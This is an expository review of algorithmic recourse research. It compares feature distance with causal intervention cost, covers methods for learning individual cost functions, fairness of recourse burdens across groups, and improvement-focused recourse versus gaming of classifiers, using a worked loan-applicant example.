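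Acceptance was not significantly related to either distance (p = 1.00 for L0 and 0.35 for L1), but willingness to act was (p < 0.001 for both). Willingness was highest for the smallest changes, fell as distance grew, and then levelled off.

The acceptance result provides little evidence about effort, because the question was about explanation. One participant gave the lowest possible score to a plan whose only change was teleworking two to four hours a day instead of zero to two. The participant was right to doubt that explanation, since the imaginary lender rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, regardless of teleworking. Tominaga and colleagues had deliberately left income out of the plans because otherwise every plan would have recommended raising it. People were more inclined to believe a long list of shortcomings. One participant who faced ten changes wrote, "Because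 I realize how much I'm not enough."

Willingness to act is closer to effort, and the study's results on it partly support feature distance. Distance predicted willingness when it was short, and recourse methods recommend the nearest accepted points. It is unclear why the curve flattens at longer distances. The eleventh change may add little effort to the first ten, or people who have already decided against a plan may not lower their rating any further. Willingness also depends on how much someone wants the loan. One participant did not want "to change various things just to apply for a loan".

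The ratings are stated intentions in an imaginary situation, and nobody carried out a plan. The study also had no causal model, so it could not calculate an intervention cost. That matters because a new manager who stays in the job will gain both years of service and management experience, which L0 counts as two changes. A participant whose plan required only longer service wrote, "All I have to do is wait a little."

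### Can researchers guess the weights?

Researchers could try to make distance a better guide to effort by giving difficult features more weight. Choudhury and colleagues tried this in a pilot study with 20 online workers and 20 imaginary loan refusals. Each refusal came with two plans, one smaller by range-scaled L1 distance and the other smaller after the researchers had weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants chose the second plan only 36% of the time, so weighted distance matched their choices less often than unweighted distance did.

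The participants also disagreed with one another. When they ranked five features, one participant placed credit score next to loan amount and another placed it at the opposite end of the list, so no single set of weights could have suited both.

### Learning costs from comparisons

People find it hard to put a number on how much harder one change is than another, but they can usually say which is harder. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, convert such answers into costs with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from pairwise contests. It gives each feature f a strength β, and the probability that someone judges f easier to change than g is:

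P(f easier than g) = exp(β_f) / (exp(β_f) + exp(β_g))

The cost of changing a feature is then −β. Suppose people say in 80 of 100 comparisons that raising their salary is easier than raising their savings. The odds are 4 to 1, so their β values differ by ln 4, or 1.39, and changing savings costs 1.39 more than changing salary.

Rawal and Lakkaraju prove that a feature ranking alone is not always enough to choose between plans. In their example, a refused applicant can either borrow less and wait until they are three years older, or move to the suburbs and earn more. Rawal and Lakkaraju compare the plans by pairing each feature in one with each feature in the other and averaging the probabilities. The table uses two sets of values for exp(β) that rank the four features in the same order.

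| Probability that the first change is easier | Amount 10, address 3, income 2, age 1 | Amount 10, address 9, income 8, age 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount or address | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Loan amount or income | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Age or address | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Age or income | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Borrowing less and waiting is the easier plan with the first set of values and the harder one with the second.

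Asking about single features can produce odd questions, such as whether race or national origin is easier to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore suggest asking people to compare whole plans. If someone prefers one plan, the method counts every feature in it as preferred to every feature in the other. In simulations with 20 features, this recovered the strengths well. But the simulated answers came from the same model that the method assumes, so they don't show that people answer this way.

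Adding the same amount to every strength in the model leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons determine only the differences between costs. But the loan applicant's recommendation depends on w, a ratio of costs. If the modeller sets the cost of changing salary at 0.5, the cost of changing savings is 1.89 and w is 3.8. If the modeller sets it at 0.3, the cost of changing savings is 1.69 and w is 5.6. An L1 distance recommends a deposit in the first case and a $25,000 raise in the second, even though people's answers to the comparisons are the same. Rawal and Lakkaraju's averaging formula avoids this problem because it uses only differences, but a distance that uses −β as its weights does not.

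The strengths also reflect how consistently people answer, not how much harder one change is than another. If everyone agreed that saving was slightly harder than earning, the estimated difference would be very large. Each feature also has the same strength whether the change is $100 or $10,000. Questions that include amounts are more informative. For example, an applicant who is indifferent between saving $1,000 and earning an extra $4,000 has a w of 4.

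### Do learned costs predict real choices?

Choudhury and colleagues tested learned weights on 41 people, in two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, participants chose between two plans for each of 25 imaginary refusals, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers. In the second, participants saw 15 new pairs of plans. In each pair, one plan was nearer by plain distance and the other was nearer by a distance that used that person's own weights.

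Participants chose the plan favoured by their own weights 80.2% of the time. Only two of the 41 chose the plain-distance plan in most cases. This is good evidence that effort, or at least preference, differs between people and that a short interview can detect the difference. It also shows that the weights can still work in practice even though the zero point in the Bradley-Terry model is arbitrary.

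The interviewers then made the preferred plan harder in small steps until the participant switched or rejected both plans. Many people had a clear limit. One would not accept a credit score target above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs.

A weighted distance cannot represent such a limit, because each extra dollar adds the same cost as the last. A 20% limit would allow the loan applicant a raise of up to $15,000. That would permit the $10,000 raise recommended under an intervention cost, but not the $25,000 raise recommended under a feature distance. So a method that ignores downstream effects may rule out a raise the applicant would be willing to seek.

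Choudhury and colleagues combined both findings in a model that first discards plans beyond a person's limits and then picks the remaining plan with the lowest weighted distance. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, or 84%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%, and the choices came from the same interviews that inspired the model.

The questions measured which plan people would be more willing to act on, and some participants had reasons other than effort. Some chose a higher credit score, for example, because it would help them later. A raise is also worth having even if the lender refuses again, so a loan applicant who chooses it over saving for that reason will appear to find saving harder than they do.

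Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, evaluated popular cost functions from a computational and a human perspective. They proposed four metrics to test whether a function meets the minimum requirements of a meaningful distance. They also used large language models in place of human labellers, prompting the models with a list of properties a cost should have. Bradley-Terry methods performed best, but only with the language models' labels, and Kenny and colleagues recommend this combination in practice.

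Extra labels would help because twenty features make 190 pairs, and few people would answer several questions about each. But even if a language model's labels match what people generally find hard, they may not match what a particular applicant finds hard, since Choudhury and colleagues found large differences between individuals. In a linear causal model, an intervention cost can also meet the requirements of a distance, so meeting them doesn't settle the choice between the two measures.

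### Advice for people whose costs are unknown

A lender that can't interview its applicants can offer several plans and hope that one suits. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, choose the plans together. They draw M possible cost functions C₁ to C_M at random and look for the set of plans S with the lowest expected minimum cost:

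EMC(S) = (1/M) × Σ (lowest Cᵢ of any plan in S)

The minimum is inside the sum because a person needs only one good plan. Suppose the lender thinks the loan applicant's w is equally likely to be 1 or 4. A $10,000 raise has a cost of 10,000 in both cases. A $5,000 deposit has a cost of 5,000 if w is 1 and 20,000 if w is 4, for an average of 12,500. If the lender offers both, the applicant picks the deposit when w is 1 and the raise when w is 4, so the average cost falls to 7,500.

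Offering a choice of plans does not make up for wrong causal assumptions. If the lender ignores the effect of salary on savings, it will offer a $25,000 raise as well as the deposit. The deposit is then the better option at both values of w, and the average stays at 12,500.

Yadav and colleagues tested their method on simulated users. Each was willing to change a random set of features and had costs that combined percentile shifts with the number of steps between values. A user counted as satisfied if at least one of ten plans cost less than 1, the cost of the hardest possible change to a single feature. The table compares the better version of their search with the method of Ustun and colleagues, the strongest alternative.

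| Dataset | Expected minimum cost | Ustun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 76% satisfied | 50% satisfied |
| Reoffending | 84% satisfied | 66% satisfied |

In a separate test on one search program, minimising expected cost satisfied 50% of users, compared with about 10% for minimising distance. If people resemble the simulated users, these gains show the value of planning for varied preferences. In the main experiments, the same random process generated both the cost functions used in the search and the users' true costs. Yadav and colleagues also tried mismatched processes and found that the method still worked well, but all the processes built costs from percentile shifts and step counts.

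Human annotators received the features and preference scores of 100 synthetic users and chose between plans as if they were those users. The annotators preferred the new method's plans in 57% of cases and those of Ustun and colleagues in 25%, with no preference in the rest. They judged 60% of the new method's plans reasonable, compared with 33% of Ustun and colleagues' plans. Because the annotators were told which features each user preferred to change, the test shows that the plans followed those preferences, but it doesn't show that anyone would find the plans easy to carry out.

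### Narrowing down a person's costs with questions

A lender that can ask a few questions should choose them carefully. If it knows only that the loan applicant's w lies between 1 and 9, it can ask whether saving $1,000 is harder than earning an extra $5,000. The answer puts w above or below 5, which halves the range. A second question chosen the same way narrows the range to a width of 2.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, do the same for a whole matrix of costs. They assume that the cost of moving from x₀ to x is:

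cost(x) = (x − x₀)ᵀ A (x − x₀)

Here A is a matrix specific to the person. When the person prefers one accepted profile to another, the program discards every matrix that gives the preferred profile a higher cost by more than a small margin. The margin allows for small errors of judgement, and a further version also allows for a share of contradictory answers. To choose the next question, the program finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set of remaining matrices. It then asks the person to compare the two profiles whose comparison would split the set as close to that centre as possible. After the last question, the program looks for advice that keeps the cost low even under the worst remaining matrix.

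After five questions, this program's advice succeeded about as often as advice from Wachter and colleagues' method, and had a lower cost on three of four datasets. Nguyen and colleagues generated the true matrices at random and simulated the answers, so the experiment tested the search without measuring what people find hard.

Their matrix can represent something that a separate weight for each feature cannot. Measure money in thousands of dollars, and suppose the loan applicant's effort is the square of the raise plus 16 times the square of the deposit. The deposit is the change in balance minus 30% of the change in salary, which gives:

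A = [2.44, −4.8; −4.8, 16]

The negative entries reduce the cost when salary and balance rise together. For a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000, the cost is 244 − 288 + 144 = 100, the square of the $10,000 raise. So a program that asks only about feature values could, in principle, learn an intervention cost without seeing a causal model. In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues show that a linear causal model with normally distributed noise leads to a cost of this form. But the program will learn the intervention cost only if the person takes the 30% into account when answering.

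### Asking about actions or about end states

Which option looks easier can depend on how the lender describes them. With w = 4, the loan applicant's $10,000 raise takes half the effort of a $5,000 deposit but leads to a slightly more distant point. The applicant chooses the raise when asked which action is easier. But if the lender shows only the resulting figures, the choice is between a salary of $75,000 with $30,000 in the bank and a salary of $85,000 with $28,000. The applicant may read the second option as two separate tasks, earning $10,000 more and saving another $3,000, which makes the deposit look easier.

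A more thoughtful applicant will realise that the raise would produce the extra savings and will choose the second option anyway. This choice can mislead a program that learns weights for an L1 distance. Under that distance, the second option is nearer only if 10,000 + 3,000w is less than 5,000w, so the program infers that w is above 5. With such a w, the nearest accepted point is a $100,000 salary and an unchanged balance. The program therefore recommends a $25,000 raise, 2.5 times what the applicant needs, even though the applicant answered accurately.

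Most of the studies above ask about end states or lists of feature changes. Some participants evidently thought about actions anyway, such as the one who could not raise their income by more than 20% without a new job. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) applies the Bradley-Terry model directly to actions, using the example that opening a new credit card is easier than paying off debt, but the researchers wrote its comparisons by hand to simulate expert advice. The preference-learning program PEAR also asks about actions, but assumes that each one changes only the feature it targets.

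No published study appears to have compared intervention cost with the effort people report or actually spend. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* calls minimal interventions "least-effort" actions, but that label follows from how the method defines cost. The user studies it reviews concern other questions. For example, participants preferred personalised plans and found it mentally demanding to rank their priorities.

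Researchers could start with the existing data from the Japanese car-loan study. Given a plausible causal graph for its features, they could calculate an intervention cost for each of the 1,738 rated plans and check whether it predicts willingness to act better than distance does. For a stronger test, they could describe the same options to refused applicants, both as actions and as end states, and then record how much time and money the applicants spent on the option they chose.

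## Does the choice of measure change who bears the burden and whether people really improve?

Suppose a lender refuses applicants from two groups, A and B, who are each 25,000 short of the required total. People in group A save 30% of any extra pay. People in group B save 10%, perhaps because more of them support relatives. If saving a dollar is four times as hard as earning one (w = 4), the nearest accepted point for everyone is a $5,000 deposit away, at a distance of 20,000, so feature distance gives both groups the same burden. Under intervention cost, an applicant in group A needs a $10,000 raise and one in group B needs $16,667, two-thirds more.

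The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If people in group B were only 15,000 short, they would have a smaller feature distance from approval than people in group A (12,000 against 20,000), but both groups would need a $10,000 raise.

### Equalising distance

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, turned this kind of comparison into a condition on the classifier. They define a person's recourse, r(x), as the distance to the nearest accepted point, and a group's recourse as the average over its refused members. They then look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies:

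|r(refused members of group A) − r(refused members of group B)| ≤ ε

Gupta and colleagues argue that recourse gives people agency, and that a lender should not offer real recourse to one group and token recourse to another. Some critics object that rules against this lower the bar for disadvantaged people. Gupta and colleagues reply that the critics assume the bar was correct to begin with.

A lender could also close the gap without changing the classifier, by recommending costlier actions to the group with easier recourse. Gupta and colleagues reject this because people in that group could still choose a less costly action.

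A support vector machine separates accepted from refused people with a boundary, and each person's distance to it has an exact formula. Gupta and colleagues add the gap in this distance between groups to the training objective as a penalty. Because changing the boundary also changes who is refused, they retrain several times, each time using the refusals from the previous round. For models without such a formula, they estimate each distance from a local linear approximation, then retrain with less weight on refused people who are far from the boundary, which allows the boundary to move towards them.

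On four datasets, the linear version reduced the gap by 52% to 90% in the training data but by only 0% to 29% in new data. A more flexible version reduced it by 23% to 55% in new data. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. These tests treated every feature as equally hard to change.

### Equalising the cost of interventions

In *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) still compare group averages, but they average the cost of the minimal intervention instead of distance. They define the group gap as the largest difference between any two groups' averages.

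The choice of measure does not always change how the burdens of different groups compare. If the classifier and the causal equations are linear and apply equally to everyone, both measures grow in proportion to a person's shortfall. With a savings rate of 30% and w = 4, every refused applicant's intervention cost is half their distance, so a group that is twice as far from approval also faces twice the intervention cost. The measures can give different relative burdens when groups differ in how their features affect one another, in what they can change or in how hard they find it to change. Nonlinear effects can also lead to different results.

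Group averages can hide unfairness to individuals under either measure. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe a classifier that accepts people whose single feature is 1. In one group the feature equals the result of a coin toss, and in the other it equals the opposite result. The classifier refuses half of each group, and the average cost is the same for both groups, but every person would have received the opposite decision in the other group. They therefore also compare each person's cost with that of a counterfactual twin, who has the same noise terms but belongs to another group.

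They prove that the individual gap is zero if the classifier uses only features that group membership does not affect, and if the available actions and their costs don't depend on the group. Perhaps few useful features are unaffected by group membership. A lender that leaves out the other features can recover some of the lost information from their noise terms, which represent the part of each feature that group membership did not cause.

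The table shows their results for support vector machines on simulated data with linear causal links.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | Gap in distance | Gap in intervention cost | Largest individual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features and group membership | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| The same, trained to equalise distance | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Only features unaffected by group | 67.4% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
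| Those features and the other features' noise terms | 89.6% | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0 |

Equalising distance reduced all three gaps here, but accuracy fell much more than Gupta and colleagues had found. The last classifier was accurate partly because the simulation supplied the true noise terms, which a lender would have to estimate.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude from their simulations that distance misrepresents unfairness when features affect one another. For example, a classifier trained to equalise distance on nonlinear data had a distance gap of 0.37 but a cost gap of only 0.02. But some of the disagreement must have other causes, because even on data with no causal links between features, one classifier had a distance gap of 0.04 and a cost gap of 0.28. They also measured distance in units of each classifier's margin, so its size can't be compared with that of the intervention cost.

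The cost gap of 0.70 in the last row is also suspicious. The noise terms follow the same distribution in both groups, so a classifier with no individual gap should have no group gap either, apart from sampling error. Each average covers only 50 people, and the search for actions used a limited grid and estimated causal equations.

### A large gap in census data

In a case study on US census records, von Kügelgen and colleagues compared eight groups defined by sex, age and nationality, with ten refused people from each. Older non-US women were the worst off by both measures. The largest gap was between them and older US men when measured by distance, and between them and older US women when measured by intervention cost.

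The largest individual gap was for an older non-US woman with a high-school education who worked 25 hours a week. Her recommended action was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. Her counterfactual twin, an older US man, could get a professional degree and a private-sector job at a cost of 5.5.

The 67 is 92 minus 25, so the cost function counts each weekly hour as one unit. On this scale, a professional degree takes about as much effort as working six more hours a week. The difference in advice may well be a sign of discrimination, but even with a correct causal model, the size of the gap would depend on how the cost function weighs education against hours.

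### Comparing people who are already similar

Counterfactual twins require a model of everything that would be different if a person belonged to another group. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* avoids this by using situation testing, a legal technique that compares a person with similar people in the protected and unprotected groups. The paper's average cost ratio is the average cost of the minimal intervention among similar people in one group divided by the average in the other, so a ratio of 1 means equal effort.

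An earlier version of this idea allowed only one feature to change. Minimal interventions can change several at once, with downstream effects, and the cost function can weight them differently.

The ratio covers only people who have recourse, so it can make a group look fortunate even when most of its members have no recourse. The paper therefore also compares the share of each group that has recourse. In its experiments everyone had recourse, so this check made no difference.

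The procedure as printed treats two groups as equal whenever the ratio of their costs is below a chosen threshold. A ratio of 0.2 would pass, even though one group would bear five times the cost of the other. Adding a minimum for the ratio would fix this.

A deeper limitation of matching is that it ignores the effort people have already made. Suppose discrimination has kept wages low in group B. A person in group B with a $75,000 salary may have worked harder to reach it than a person in group A who earns the same, but the test compares only what each must do next. If the same classifier and causal equations apply to both, two people with the same features need the same action, and the test finds no disparity.

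### Is equal cost a good standard?

One group can bear far more of the total burden even when average costs are equal. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, describe a case where a lender refuses 1,000 people from one group and 100 from another of the same size. If each group has 2,000 members and refused people in both face an average cost of 10,000, the cost per member is 5,000 in the first group and 500 in the second. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore multiply the average cost by the share of the group that is refused.

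They also object that the usual comparison ignores whether the refusal was correct. Someone who would have repaid the loan has to make an effort only because the classifier made a mistake. The social burden of a group measures this:

social burden = average cost for qualified people who are refused × share of qualified people who are refused

Their third objection is that a lender can achieve equality by making recourse harder for the better-off group, which helps no one. They recommend also reporting the burden of the worst-off group.

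To reduce that burden, they train a classifier, calculate the cost of recourse for each qualified person it refuses, and retrain with more weight on people with higher costs. The method, MISOB, repeats these steps and does not require data on anyone's group. The table compares results by race on census records, using the recourse method of Wachter and colleagues.

| Training | Accuracy | Burden of worst-off group | Largest gap in burden | Lowest share of qualified people accepted |
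|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 1.28 | 0.01 | 27% |
| Equal acceptance of qualified people | 80% | 1.55 | 0.01 | 37% |
| MISOB | 82% | 0.79 | 0.16 | 59% |

MISOB has the largest gap, but even its worst-off group has a lower burden than any group under ordinary training. An auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer the ordinary classifier. The middle row is weaker evidence, because the share of qualified people accepted varied greatly between runs.

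Most of MISOB's improvement seems to come from accepting more qualified people, not from lowering the cost of recourse. If the group with the highest burden also had the highest share of wrongly refused people, that share fell from 73% to 41%, which would by itself reduce the burden by 44%. The burden actually fell by 38%. The share of people wrongly refused does not depend on how cost is measured, but the burden per person does. Barrainkua and colleagues used L2 distance, so their burden per person includes downstream changes that take no effort.

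Sometimes no useful classifier can equalise the cost of recourse between groups. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe two groups whose incomes both centre on the approval threshold but have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The classifier is always right and refuses half of each group, but the average refused person needs 0.80 more income in the first group and 1.60 more in the second. Because income is the only feature, distance and intervention cost are the same here. To equalise the two groups' costs by changing the classifier, the lender would have to approve everyone or no one.

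Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest a subsidy instead. In one version, everyone in the second group with an income more than 1.5 below the threshold receives 1.5. This changes no decisions but moves the poorest applicants closer to approval, and it reduces the average gap from 0.80 to about 0.12. Whoever funds the subsidy bears its cost, while the lender bears the cost of changing the classifier.

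### Changing the prediction but not the outcome

An applicant can sometimes change a lender's prediction of repayment without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose the loan applicant borrows $5,000 from a relative the day before applying and returns it the day after. The balance reaches $30,000 and the lender approves the loan, but the applicant is no more likely to repay the lender. If asking the relative takes as much effort as earning an extra $500, the intervention cost is 500, compared with 10,000 for the raise. A method with a correct causal model and a correct measure of effort would therefore recommend borrowing from the relative.

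König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call an action gaming if it leads to acceptance without improvement, where improvement means a change in the actual outcome that the classifier predicts. Their example is a hospital that admits visitors only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. Vaccination affects infection, and infection affects symptoms. Getting vaccinated costs 0.5, and suppressing symptoms with cough drops costs 0.1.

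The model relies mainly on symptoms, so it rejects visitors who have them even if they are vaccinated. A method based on feature distance recommends removing the symptoms. A method based on interventions also accounts for the fact that vaccination would work, since it would prevent the infection and therefore the symptoms. But it still recommends removing the symptoms with cough drops, because they cost a fifth as much, and the visitor gets in just as infectious as before.

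The fault lies in the condition that the action must satisfy. Minimal interventions account for the effects of features on one another but require only that the prediction change. König and colleagues add the true outcome, Y, to the causal model and change the requirement:

minimise cost(a) over a, subject to P(Y = 1 after a) ≥ p

Here Y = 1 is the good outcome and p is the required probability, such as 95%. Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the method weights both possibilities by their predicted probabilities. If every action has some cost, the method recommends acting only on causes of the outcome, because nothing else can improve it.

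König and colleagues do not also require the current classifier to accept the result, because they argue that this condition is either redundant or excludes real improvements that the classifier fails to recognise. A lender that promises to approve applicants who game the classifier commits itself to wrong decisions.

But the applicant still needs the loan. If the lender's scores remain accurate after people act, the average score after the action is p. People above the acceptance threshold t have scores of at most 1 and everyone else has a score of at most t. If q is the share accepted, then p ≤ q + (1 − q)t, so:

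q ≥ (p − t) / (1 − t)

With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% are accepted. König and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier stays accurate on average for groups of similar people who act on causes of the outcome, if there are no hidden confounders. For advice tailored to one individual, the guarantee requires a new predictor that also uses the person's earlier features and the action they took.

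### What improvement costs

König and colleagues tested three methods on simulated people. In one simulation, an employer predicts programming skill from education, experience and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The others include a larger version of the Covid example and one where every feature is a cause of the outcome. The table shows the individual versions of the causal methods with a 95% target. "Refits" are other classifiers trained on the same original data.

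| Simulation | Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by refits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming skill | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Minimal intervention | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Minimal intervention | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |
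| Every feature a cause | Nearest counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Minimal intervention | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |

In the skill simulation, the minimal intervention is to polish one's GitHub profile, while real improvement takes a degree or more experience and costs about 100 times as much. König and colleagues set these costs by hand, so the ratio is not evidence about real effort. The pattern of improvement is more informative, as moving from distance to intervention cost lowered the cost of gaming and did not reduce gaming.

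When every feature is a cause of the outcome, gaming is impossible, yet only about half of the people who followed a minimal intervention improved. The intervention is meant to raise a person's score just above the threshold of 0.5, and about half of the people with such a score have the good outcome.

König and colleagues argue that improvement also benefits applicants, because gaming may stop working when the lender changes its model. The skill results support this, but in the Covid simulation gaming still worked after nearly every refit. An applicant there would have little selfish reason to prefer improvement, which costs almost four times as much.

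Improvement is also the wrong aim for someone who should have been accepted already. The wrongly refused applicants that Barrainkua and colleagues describe would repay the loan without changing anything. König and colleagues recognise that people may want to contest a decision, for example if a model refuses them because of a spurious link with their country of origin. They suggest adding an explanation that reveals such a reason. They also accept that gaming may be justified when the classifier's task is morally questionable.

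### When the lender retrains on the results

The refits in the table used data from before anyone acted. In the smaller hospital example, König and colleagues also retrained the model on a mix of the old data and data from people who had taken cough drops. Having no symptoms had become a weaker sign of health, so the new model refused everyone who was unvaccinated. Based on the example's probabilities, only about 13% of the people who had followed the advice would still get in, all of them already vaccinated.

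*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* models this process of advice, response and retraining. The lender gives each applicant a score, **w**·x, where **w** lists its weights on the features. Applicants do not aim for a threshold. Each chooses the action a that gives the largest increase in score after subtracting its cost:

maximise **w**·(x + Gᵀa) − (1/κ) aᵀCa

The matrix C sets the cost of changing each feature, and a larger κ makes every action cheaper. G contains the total effect of each action on each feature, including downstream effects, and comes from the linear derivation of intervention cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives G**w** = (2/κ)Ca, so the best action is:

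a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G**w**

G**w** is the gain in score from one more unit of each feature, and C⁻¹ makes the action smaller for features that take more effort to change. For the loan applicant, G**w** is 2.5 for salary and 5 for balance. If effort is the square of the raise plus 16 times the square of the deposit, the best action is to raise salary by $8 for every $1 deposited. With κ = 6,400, that means an $8,000 raise and a $1,000 deposit, which bring the total to exactly 225,000. Without downstream effects, G**w** would be 1 for salary, and the best action would raise salary by only $3.20 for every $1 deposited.

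The formula does not contain x, so everyone receives the same advice. An applicant who is 50,000 short would be told to get the same $8,000 raise and deposit the same $1,000, and would still be refused. Applicants whom the lender would have approved anyway also act on the advice.

A second matrix gives the effect of each action on the true outcome. After people respond, the lender retrains on their new features and outcomes, gives new advice, and repeats. A model is stable if retraining on people's responses to it produces the same model.

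Retraining can discourage gaming. Suppose a single feature and the outcome both average zero, the feature has a variance of 1, and the lender's initial weight on it is 0.8. Let C = 1 and κ = 2, so each person raises the feature by an amount equal to the weight. If this increase has no effect on the outcome, retraining gives a weight of 0.8 / (1 + 0.8²) = 0.49. People then game less, so the next weight is higher, at 0.65, and the weight eventually settles at 0.59. If raising the feature by one unit instead improves the outcome by 0.8, the weight stays at 0.8, so retraining lowers the reward only for changes that don't help.

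This depends on the lender's score having no constant term. Everyone's feature rises by the same amount, so a lender with a constant term could keep the weight at 0.8 and subtract the average gain from everyone's score. People would then have to keep gaming just to keep their original scores. In practice, some people would respond more than others and the weight might change, but the model does not include such differences.

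Retraining may also fail to converge. With κ = 10 in the same example, the weight on the feature swings between about 0.05 and 0.75. When the weight is low, people stop gaming the feature, so it becomes informative again and the lender raises the weight.

### Results on loan and credit-card data

The paper reports tests of this model on semi-synthetic loan applications with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, condensed into six features. On the loan data, full retraining settled quickly when κ was small but not when it was 5, 10 or 15. Updating the weights in small steps was steadier. On the Taiwan data, full retraining settled within a few rounds at every κ tested. The paper's proof guarantees this only for κ below about 0.00000001, so it does not cover the experiments.

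Stable models predicted outcomes after recourse better than a model trained only on the original data, and their advantage grew with κ. They were also close to the best models that a long random search found.

On both the loan and Taiwan data, the advice shifted towards upstream or downstream features, whichever took less effort to change. In another test, all permitted changes took equal effort, and people could not directly change savings in the loan data or the credit limit in the Taiwan data. Both features still changed substantially because people acted on the features' causes. A feature distance would count these indirect changes as effort.

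Downstream features that are easy to change encourage gaming only if changing them doesn't affect repayment. If larger savings help a borrower get through a bad month, following advice to save is an improvement, even though savings come late in the causal chain. The experimental results include prediction error and where people acted, but not how much of that action was gaming.

They also don't show that real borrowers would repay more. The outcomes in the Taiwan data are probabilities from a logistic regression on the same features, not repayments observed after anyone followed advice. As printed, the outcomes are probabilities of default, although the model treats higher scores as better. The formula for the loan data has a similar problem, because higher income and savings lower the approval score. If the code matches the formulas, the advice points in the wrong direction on both datasets.
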